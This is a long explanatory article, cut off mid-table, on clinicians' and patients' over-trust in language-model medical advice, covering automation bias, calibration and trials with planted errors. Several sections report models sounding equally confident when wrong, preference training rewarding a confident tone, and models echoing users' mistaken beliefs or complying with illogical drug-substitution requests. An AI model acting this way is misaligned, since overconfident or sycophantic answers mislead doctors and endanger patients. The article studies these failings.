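# Over-trust in language models used for clinical advice, and the concern that models will learn from their own output

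## What does it mean to trust a language model too much?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, is the best-known product built around one. Doctors and patients now ask such programs medical questions every day. They trust a model too much when they give its answer more weight than its chance of being right justifies. Part of the difficulty is that the answers are often good, because a person who has read twenty good answers has little reason to doubt the next one.

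Some researchers also worry that models will learn from their own output, which Avishek Choudhury and Zaira Chaudhry described in 2024 as a self-referential learning loop. Text that models write enters health records and medical literature, and developers may then train later models on it. If people have stopped checking that text, errors could pass from one generation of models to the next while clinicians lose the skill to catch them.

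### How the models work and where people meet them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in web pages, books and articles, adjusting its billions of internal numbers when it predicts wrongly. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text. Its answers are usually correct on well-covered subjects because the training favoured correct statements, but the same process can produce a wrong drug dose in equally fluent prose. Many medical products therefore add a search step, in which software retrieves journal articles or guidelines and the model writes its answer from them, with citations.

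People get clinical advice from these models in roughly three settings: general chatbots, which anyone can use; reference tools for professionals, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions; and software that works inside or alongside the electronic health record (the digital file of a patient's notes, results and treatments), where a model may draft a visit note, summarise a chart or propose a reply to a patient's message. These categories increasingly overlap. The Miami Herald described a first wave of products that transcribe and summarise visits, known as AI scribes, and a second wave that advises on diagnosis and treatment at the bedside, with the scribe maker Abridge now adding decision support and the long-established reference work UpToDate adding a chatbot.

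One doctor may use several of these tools in a day. OpenAI's promotional publication *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Margie Albers, a family physician in Miles City, Montana, who uses an AI scribe to draft visit notes and OpenEvidence to check diagnoses and guidelines. Trust works differently in these two uses. When Albers looks up a guideline, she has a question in mind and can judge whether the answer addresses it. A drafted note doesn't answer a question she asked, so she has to read it as an editor and notice what is wrong.

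### How many people use them

The largest count of clinicians comes from a study of one product, OpenEvidence, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 by researchers at Harvard Medical School, Brigham and Women's Hospital and elsewhere. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52 percent of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and diagnosis made up 13.9 percent.

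*When the answer will be there* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the paper, describes the study in more detail. It covered 952,008 US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who sent about 271 million questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 percent of those questions fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. One would expect clinicians to want help with questions outside their field, but they are also least equipped to recognise a bad answer to them. Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them.

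The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and early February, covered the use of all kinds of AI among 1,692 physicians. Its headline figure of 81 percent slightly overstates use, since it includes 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Seventy-two percent used at least one tool, up from 48 percent in 2024. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, three times the 2024 level. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 19 percent to draft replies to patients' messages, and 17 percent for help with diagnosis. Not all of this involves language models, though the summaries and drafts very probably do.

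About a third of US adults have used AI chatbots for health. In June 2026, 34 percent said they ever do, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health policy organisation KFF found that 32 percent had used chatbots for health information in the past year, in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Regular use is lower but growing quickly. In a May poll by KFF (2026), 29 percent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years before.

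The only worldwide figures come from the companies themselves. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or a little over 200 million people, asked about healthcare each week. By July the company's figure was more than 300 million a week (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Doctors hear about only some of this use. In the American Medical Association survey, 30 percent of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said that most of their patients told them about it.

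### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Concern about over-trust is older than language models. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the flying, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happened to the crew's vigilance. They used the term automation bias for the habit of treating an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. More generally, it is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgment.

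Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with ordinary instruments alone and some with an additional automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its instructions when these contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always correct. Ignorance cannot explain this result, because they had the correct information throughout.

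Trusting automated advice too much can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on advice that is wrong, while an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Recent writing on clinical AI also makes this distinction. For example, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a commentary by van Zyl (2026), describes a commission error as following wrong advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it.

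Both kinds of error can occur in breast screening. If software marks a harmless shadow on a mammogram as suspicious, and a radiologist who would otherwise have passed it recalls the woman for a biopsy, that is a commission error. If the software leaves a visible tumour unmarked and the radiologist moves on because of this, that is an omission error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer.

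With language models, omission errors may be the harder kind to guard against. A radiologist can still look at all of an unmarked mammogram, but a paragraph of advice contains no trace of a drug interaction it fails to mention. Drafted notes have the same problem. According to van Zyl, reviews of AI scribes have found omissions, misplaced attributions and subtle inventions that clinicians had to correct, and none of the systems reviewed was consistently free of error. A doctor who signs a draft without noticing that an allergy is missing, and later prescribes from it, has made an omission error without asking for advice.

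Medicine had automation well before chatbots. Clinical decision support software warns of drug interactions, for example, or reads electrocardiograms. For their systematic review *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt selected 74 of 13,821 papers, covering healthcare and other fields. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall with decision support. But wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice.

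Both findings can be true, and much of the argument about AI in medicine comes from people citing one as if it refuted the other. A system that is right nine times in ten can improve the average decision while making the tenth one worse than it would have been without the system. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the tenth decision is and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

Language models make the last part harder. A drug interaction checker does one job, and a hospital can measure how often its alerts are wrong. An LLM accepts questions on any subject, and its reliability varies from one question to the next. Users usually have no figure for how reliable it is on the question they asked.

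### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is different from reliance, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of the difference. It defines trust as the attitude of expecting a system to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A junior doctor with six patients waiting at four in the morning may accept a drafted plan she has little confidence in because checking it would take twenty minutes, while a consultant who thinks highly of the same tool may never use it.

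The surveys mostly measure attitudes and habits. Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of Americans who use chatbots for health find the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5 percent find it of little or no help. KFF asked adults whether they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69 percent were confident that they could, compared with 51 percent of those who use it occasionally or never. The regular users may have learned to spot errors, or they may simply not have noticed any. Their answers are consistent with both explanations, because nobody tested their judgment on actual advice.

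Lee and See judge whether trust is healthy by how well it matches what the system can do, which they call calibration. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and this is important for LLMs. Suppose a model is right 98 percent of the time about common adult doses and 60 percent of the time about rare childhood diseases. A doctor who treats every answer as about 80 percent reliable might be correct on average over a working week, but would still over-trust the model on the rare diseases and under-trust it on the common doses. To be useful, calibrated trust has to rise and fall with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand.

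Sánchez describes two opposite patterns in how clinicians rely on a language model. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms her own hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors her judgment, and she defers to the system when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale, and nobody has yet measured where real clinicians fall on it.

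### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

Ideally, a person follows a language model's advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Under-reliance gets less attention but can harm a patient just as badly.

The invented counts below are for three doctors who each receive 100 pieces of advice. For simplicity, every case has one right answer.

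| | Right advice, followed | Right advice, rejected | Wrong advice, followed | Wrong advice, rejected | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| Dr B | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| Dr C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

All three doctors follow 90 percent of the advice, so a hospital that logged only how often its doctors accepted the model's suggestions could not tell them apart. Yet Dr A followed 2 of the 10 wrong answers and Dr B followed 9. Dr B accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so her accepting an answer gives no indication of whether it is right. She would have made 90 correct decisions if she had accepted everything. With her own pattern she can make at most 82 (the 81 right answers she followed, plus one if she replaced the wrong answer she rejected with the right one), while Dr A can make up to 96.

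Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows. Dr C received no wrong advice, so her over-reliance cannot be calculated. From her record, she may be a careful reader who mistakenly doubted the advice ten times, or someone who would have followed any wrong advice.

The general relation is simple. If *a* is the proportion of advice that is right, then

share followed = *a* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong advice followed)

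As models improve, *a* approaches 1 and the last term approaches zero. The overall acceptance rate is then almost useless for judging how a doctor behaves when the model is wrong, and she has fewer chances to find out in everyday practice. The harm per hundred cases also shrinks. If a model errs once in a thousand answers, a doctor who follows every error is over-reliant in the strict sense, but she may still do better by her patients than a sceptic who overrules the model on hunches.

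Researchers who want to measure over-reliance usually plant the errors themselves. In a vignette study, participants judge written patient cases instead of real patients, so the experimenters know the right answer and can decide which advice will be wrong. They also need a comparison, either a group that gets no advice or each participant's own answer before seeing the advice, because some doctors would have made the same mistake unaided. Planting errors makes the study less realistic. If a third of the advice in an experiment is wrong and a deployed model errs far less often, the experiment can show how people respond to an error, but estimating how many patients that affects also requires the model's error rate in actual use.

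## Why do confident answers win more trust than they deserve?

To match their trust to a model's reliability, readers need some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Colleagues often give that sign through their tone. If a pharmacist gives one dose without hesitating but wants to look up the next, the doctor on the phone knows to double-check the second. A language model's tone is a much poorer guide, partly because of how the model generates text.

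### What the wording leaves out

To produce each word (or piece of a word), a model computes a score *z* for every candidate in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(word *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a doctor asks which of four drugs to give first, and the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to drug A and 0.35 to drug B. She will most likely read "drug A" followed by a paragraph of reasons, much the same answer she would have read if the probabilities had been 0.98 and 0.01. The answer leaves out the probabilities, so she can't tell from it that B was a serious contender.

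These internal probabilities are an imperfect measure of doubt. They apply to words, and many wordings can carry the same advice, so a low probability sometimes means only that there were several ways to phrase the sentence. For longer answers, researchers often ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in substance.

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates a reply such as "95 percent" word by word, just as it generates everything else. That figure may track the model's internal probabilities closely or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to compare such figures with a record of right and wrong answers.

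According to *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, older clinical software typically gave an alert or a number, such as a 78 percent risk of sepsis, and left the physician to interpret it. A language model produces a fluent narrative that already includes the interpretation. In *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) argue that confident wording can hide a model's uncertainty, and warn that users may not readily notice clinically significant errors in management advice.

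### Measuring overconfidence

Confidence calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. The most common summary of it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's *N* answers into groups by confidence. For each group *g*, containing *n* answers, they take the distance between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. They then average these distances, giving larger groups more weight:

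ECE = Σ (*n*₍g₎ / *N*) × |accuracy₍g₎ − confidence₍g₎|

If a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) for that single group is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, and the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it then gives 100 answers at 60 percent confidence and 60 are right, the second group has no error. The ECE over all 200 answers falls to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, even though the model is still overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first 100.

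A model that states 70 percent confidence in every answer and gets 70 percent of them right has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but a doctor still can't tell which 30 answers in a hundred to distrust. In Lee and See's account of trust, this is a problem of resolution. It can be assessed by checking whether the model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The weaker models tended to state more confidence. The small model Qwen2-7B was right 46 percent of the time with an average confidence of 76 percent. Overconfidence wasn't universal, since GPT-4o was right 74 percent of the time with an average confidence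 of 63 percent. The more worrying result is that the models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. GPT-4o showed the largest difference, with average confidence only 5.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and the smallest difference for any model was 0.6 points.

Researchers still report this pattern in 2026. Maximin Lange of King's College London tested models on medical cases with colleagues there and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models would make a fluent recommendation about a patient whose context was new to them, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. A thoughtful clinician, Lange said, would have asked for more information first. Lange was describing a trend and gave no error rate, but the trend concerns unusual patients, for whom a warning would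 be most useful.

Overconfidence matters more when answers are less accurate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) reported a test in which the researcher Nicholas Tiller asked five chatbots 250 health questions. Just over half the answers were correct, and Tiller considered one in five of the wrong ones dangerous. The test didn't measure confidence, but a reader who took each answer to be 90 percent reliable would have overestimated the chatbots' accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

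As models improve, the gap between how sure they sound and how often they are right shrinks, even if their tone never changes. A model that always sounds 95 percent sure is well calibrated once it is right 95 percent of the time. But its wrong answers will still sound as confident as its right ones, and users will be more used to believing it.

### How training on preferences can reward a confident tone

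Part of the mismatch probably comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's attempts. In the usual procedure, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)))

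Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that raters score highly. For example, a rater who cannot check a child's dose of paracetamol may well pick a plain answer over a hedged one because it reads better. If enough raters do this, a confident tone earns a higher score whether or not the dose is right.

There is evidence for the separate steps. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined collections of human ratings and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that one model's ECE on multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the later stages of training. The model's internal probabilities had become less reliable, so the damage was not limited to its wording.

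An average error of seven points is still fairly modest. OpenAI's comparison covers only one model, now more than three years old, and doesn't separate the effect of preference ratings from the rest of the later training. There is good evidence that preference training can reward overconfidence, but we can only guess how much of the confident tone in today's medical answers it explains.

### How readers judge an answer they cannot check

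Even a model whose internal confidence was very well calibrated would mislead people if they judged its answers by something other than that confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions and short-answer trivia, and the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers called the difference between the participants' estimates and the models' internal confidence the calibration gap. They called the difference in how well those estimates and that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

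People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Later trials of displayed confidence are based on the same idea.

This is good evidence that length and wording cause over-trust, because the researchers varied them deliberately. But the participants were not doctors judging patient cases, and a specialist reading about her own field has better grounds than length for judging an answer.

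Length plausibly persuades readers because it is a reasonably good guide to how much a person knows. A medical student who doesn't understand low blood sodium will struggle to write four orderly paragraphs about it, so an examiner can learn something from seeing them. A language model can write them just as easily when the conclusion is wrong, so readers can't reliably judge its answers the same way.

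Fluency may work in a similar way. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easier to read against the background. But a legible sentence is different from a polished medical answer, and the idea that fluency alone makes people trust chatbots more is closer to a reasonable extrapolation than a finding.

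Expertise should protect people from trusting a model too much, but only on subjects they know well. Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024), in *Large Language Models and User Trust*, distinguish users who give a model work they could do themselves from users who turn to it because they lack the knowledge. Their example of the second group is a general practitioner treating an unusual case of psoriasis, whose lack of knowledge also makes it hard for her to judge the model's answer. They offer no data on this, but her position is common, given how many of the questions to OpenEvidence fell outside the clinician's own field.

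### The disappearance of the disclaimer

A written warning could in principle offset a confident tone, but later models gave one less often than those released in 2022 and 2023. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines. Between late February and mid-April 2025, they asked 17 models from five developers each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

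Among models released in 2022, 26.3 percent of answers carried a disclaimer. The share fell to 12.4 percent for 2023 models, 7.5 percent for 2024 models and 0.97 percent for 2025 models. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers. The 2025 figure is more reliable because disclaimers were rare in all four models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, and the other two gave them in about 2 percent of answers.

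GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely added disclaimers where readers would most want them. It included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7 percent of those about emergencies and 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, added a disclaimer to 26.9 percent of mammograms and 68.8 percent of chest X-rays. They also found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. The researchers consider this a hazard, because even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, and users who see no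 disclaimer aren't reminded of that. One could also see the pattern as reasonable, since a more accurate model deserves less suspicion.

A later count, limited to mental health, found somewhat more disclaimers. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 patient cases, each in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the patient. They followed each version with five questions, sent every combination three times to each of 41 models, and got 35,055 answers. About 11 percent of the answers included a disclaimer, while 85 percent advised the user to consult a professional.

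This doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back. Flathers and colleagues used another language model to identify disclaimers, defined them more broadly, and looked only at mental health, where the earlier count had found more disclaimers than in most other subjects. But their second figure shows that models that no longer state what they are still send people to a doctor most of the time, at least on mental health.

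The same researchers found that tone depended on who seemed to be asking. Given the same clinical facts, many models answered clinicians in the style of a professional consultation and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. Medical shorthand in a question gives a model no more evidence for its answer, so if the clinician's version has fewer hedges, doctors are getting a more confident answer based on the same information.

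Both studies counted words in answers and did not observe readers, so it is unclear how much the lost disclaimers would have reduced trust. A standard sentence at the end of every answer would probably do little. Like the model that always states 70 percent confidence, it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and people can learn to skip it. Sharma and colleagues want warnings that vary with the seriousness of the question.

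### Why people stop checking

Most people use a chatbot more than once, and their experience with earlier answers affects how carefully they read the next one. The classic test of this effect is a 1993 aviation psychology study in which Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. Those whose system had a constant level of reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths for those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods.

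In the experiment, people easily noticed the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, but they became complacent when they had other things to do. People in most clinics also have other things to do, but reading a paragraph of advice differs from noticing that a needle has moved, so the finding may not apply to clinical advice.

Choudhury and Chaudhry propose that the same thing happens with language models. They suggest that a run of accurate answers builds "blind trust", which leads a doctor to accept suggestions without much verification. She may discount later findings that contradict a diagnosis the model confirmed, or doubt her own expertise when the model disagrees with her and take its answer as the safer option. The paper is conceptual, so they did not measure these effects, though older work on automation supports the first step.

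Reading less carefully can also be a response to cost. Suppose that checking an answer against its source takes three minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. With an error in every tenth answer, a doctor spends 30 minutes of checking for each error she finds. With an error in every hundredth, she spends five hours. More generally, a check is worth making when

(chance of an error) × (harm that catching it would prevent) > (cost of the check)

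As models improve, the expected harm from leaving any given answer unchecked falls, while the effort of checking it stays the same. It is therefore sensible for a doctor to gradually stop checking trivial answers. The habit becomes dangerous if it spreads to questions where an error could do great harm, such as the dose of a blood thinner, because nothing in the answer on her screen shows that the stakes are higher.

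Checking output also takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying these tools. Choudhury and Chaudhry observe that if staff must verify every output thoroughly, they may use up the time that automation saved. They suggest using the models where the benefit is greatest and designing output that people can check quickly.

Some evidence on the time that correction takes now comes from one kind of task, replying to patients' messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies, which researchers presented at a computational linguistics conference in July. The drafts introduced errors and unnecessary details, and removing them can slow physicians down instead of saving them time. A doctor in a hurry can avoid this extra work by sending the draft unedited.

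Hospitals meanwhile ask clinicians to check more AI output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to AI reviewers, who act as the final filter for the software's drafts and alerts. They have to watch for errors, often with little insight into how the system reached its conclusion. This makes checking slower, because the only reliable way to verify an unexplained conclusion is to work the problem out again.

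### When the answer repeats the user's mistake

Errors can start with the person asking as well as with the model. If the model repeats the person's mistake in its answer, the answer seems to support it.

In *When helpfulness backfires* (Shan Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Mass General Brigham asked five models to write messages telling people to avoid a drug and take the same drug under another name instead. They used 50 pairs of brand and generic names. Three GPT-4-class models from OpenAI complied all 50 times, and Llama3-8B complied 47 times. Llama3-70B, the most resistant model, rejected only 21 requests. The models could match the names correctly, so lack of knowledge can't explain this. The likelier cause is training that rewards helpful answers, because going along with a request usually looks helpful.

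Real patients are more likely to arrive with a mistaken belief than an incoherent instruction. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports simulated consultations in which some of the patients held such beliefs. The models' performance deteriorated markedly in those consultations but not in the unbiased ones, and the less capable models deteriorated most. The models' wrong answers tended to match the patient's misconception. Such errors are harder to catch because the patient already believes the answer and because, according to the study, people often find a chatbot at least as credible as a clinician.

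Doctors can have the same effect on a model. In a randomized trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 US physicians worked through written cases, with either the physician or the AI giving the first opinion. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, highlights an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen the physician's list, compared with 3 percent when it went first.

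Some of that repetition may be harmless, because a physician's three diagnoses are often reasonable and an assistant that has seen them might include them for completeness. Physicians' reasoning scores were 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the comparison shows that a doctor learns little when a model agrees with a diagnosis she has just typed in.

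### Do the errors cancel out or add up?

According to Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, a late 2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. The paper disputes a common defense of pairing doctors with AI, that each will catch the other's mistakes. Bihorac discusses what is very probably the same paper, a review by W. Michael Brode. The review recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before they consult AI and asks developers to build that opportunity into the software.

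Whether errors cancel depends on how independent they are. The probability that both parties are wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(doctor wrong) × P(model wrong, given that the doctor is wrong)

In this invented example of 100 cases, the doctor's first diagnosis is wrong 20 times. In the first column, the model doesn't see her diagnosis and is wrong a tenth of the time, whether or not she is right. In the second, it sees her diagnosis first, repeats half of her errors, and agrees with her slightly more often when she is right.

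| Outcome | Model has not seen her diagnosis | Model has seen her diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |

The model's accuracy falls only from 90 to 86 percent, which a hospital might not notice, but the number of the doctor's mistakes that it could correct falls from 18 to 10. Agreement between them also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, though the doctor will probably find it just as reassuring. If they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, their shared answer is correct 97 percent of the time in the first column (72 of 74) and 88 percent in the second (76 of 86).

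Even the first column is optimistic, because a misleading case can fool a doctor and a model separately, particularly if they reason alike. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring, the habit of holding on to early information despite later evidence. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and the heart tracing shows complete heart block. A model that anchors on the epilepsy answers "seizure", as a tired doctor might. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) summarises a study in the journal NEJM AI in which models making clinical recommendations showed many of the biases familiar from human doctors, often more strongly. An exception was the neglect of base rates, meaning how common a disease is to begin with.

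The claim that errors add up therefore has decent support at each step, from the shared biases to the copied diagnoses, but weaker support for the whole sequence. That would take evidence that doctors who reveal their diagnosis first make more final errors than doctors who don't, and the Stanford and Microsoft trial found no significant difference in overall reasoning scores between its two orders. The claim also doesn't imply that doctors are better off alone. In the second column of the table, the model still contradicts ten of the doctor's twenty mistakes. If she accepts most of those corrections and rejects the model's four wrong objections, she makes far fewer mistakes than she would alone.

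Brode's remedy takes little effort and should help most with copied errors, since a model can't repeat a diagnosis it hasn't seen. Committing to a view helps less with errors the model makes on its own. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI system became progressively less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

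## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a language model?

In experiments, doctors follow wrong advice from a language model often enough to be a concern, though far from always. In the study with the clearest count, physicians who had already reached the right answer abandoned it in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong. In other studies, the effect ranged from almost nothing among senior radiology residents to about half of all decisions when researchers told a model to mislead. Much of this variation comes from who took part and how the researchers produced the wrong advice, so no single percentage applies to clinicians in general.

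### A trial with planted errors

The best-known test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan and published in NEJM AI in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

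Bihorac describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day, and her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had never received. Accepting the ALS diagnosis would be a commission error in the strict sense, because the antibody result available to the physician supported myasthenia gravis.

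The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For the main score, physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. This score therefore reflected their reasoning as well as their answer. A second measure covered only the top diagnosis.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
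|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate what happened on the flawed cases, because half the cases in the second group came with sound advice. Suppose the physicians in that group did as well on their three sound cases as the physicians with error-free advice. Their score *x* on the three flawed cases then follows from

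73.3 = ½ × 84.9 + ½ × *x*

which gives *x* = 61.7, a drop of about 23 points. The same sum for the top diagnosis also gives about 62 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for physicians with good advice. The assumption may not hold, since a physician who spots one blatant error might start to doubt the sound answers too. On the other hand, only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. The rest can't have been misled by advice they never read, so the effect on those who did read it was presumably larger.

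The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference between its two groups came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting. If physicians working alone would have scored 75 percent, good advice raised one group's score by ten points and the mixture of good and bad advice left the other's roughly unchanged. If they would have scored 85 percent, good advice added nothing and the errors caused the whole difference. An earlier experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy. Its 457 US clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate than that baseline when they saw systematically biased predictions, but the predictions came from an image model.

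Bihorac points out that the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant took it. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them from wrong advice. Sánchez grades the evidence on automation bias as a "signal", meaning that it rests on single studies or on designs that leave other explanations open. That seems fair for a trial of 44 people, although a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later randomized trial, tested a further remedy on physicians with AI training.

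### Errors that the model made by itself

Researchers who plant errors may choose ones that are easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used natural mistakes instead. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds, with citations. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital could install on its own computers.

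Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all of them past residency, answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own. The published counts give this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
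|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

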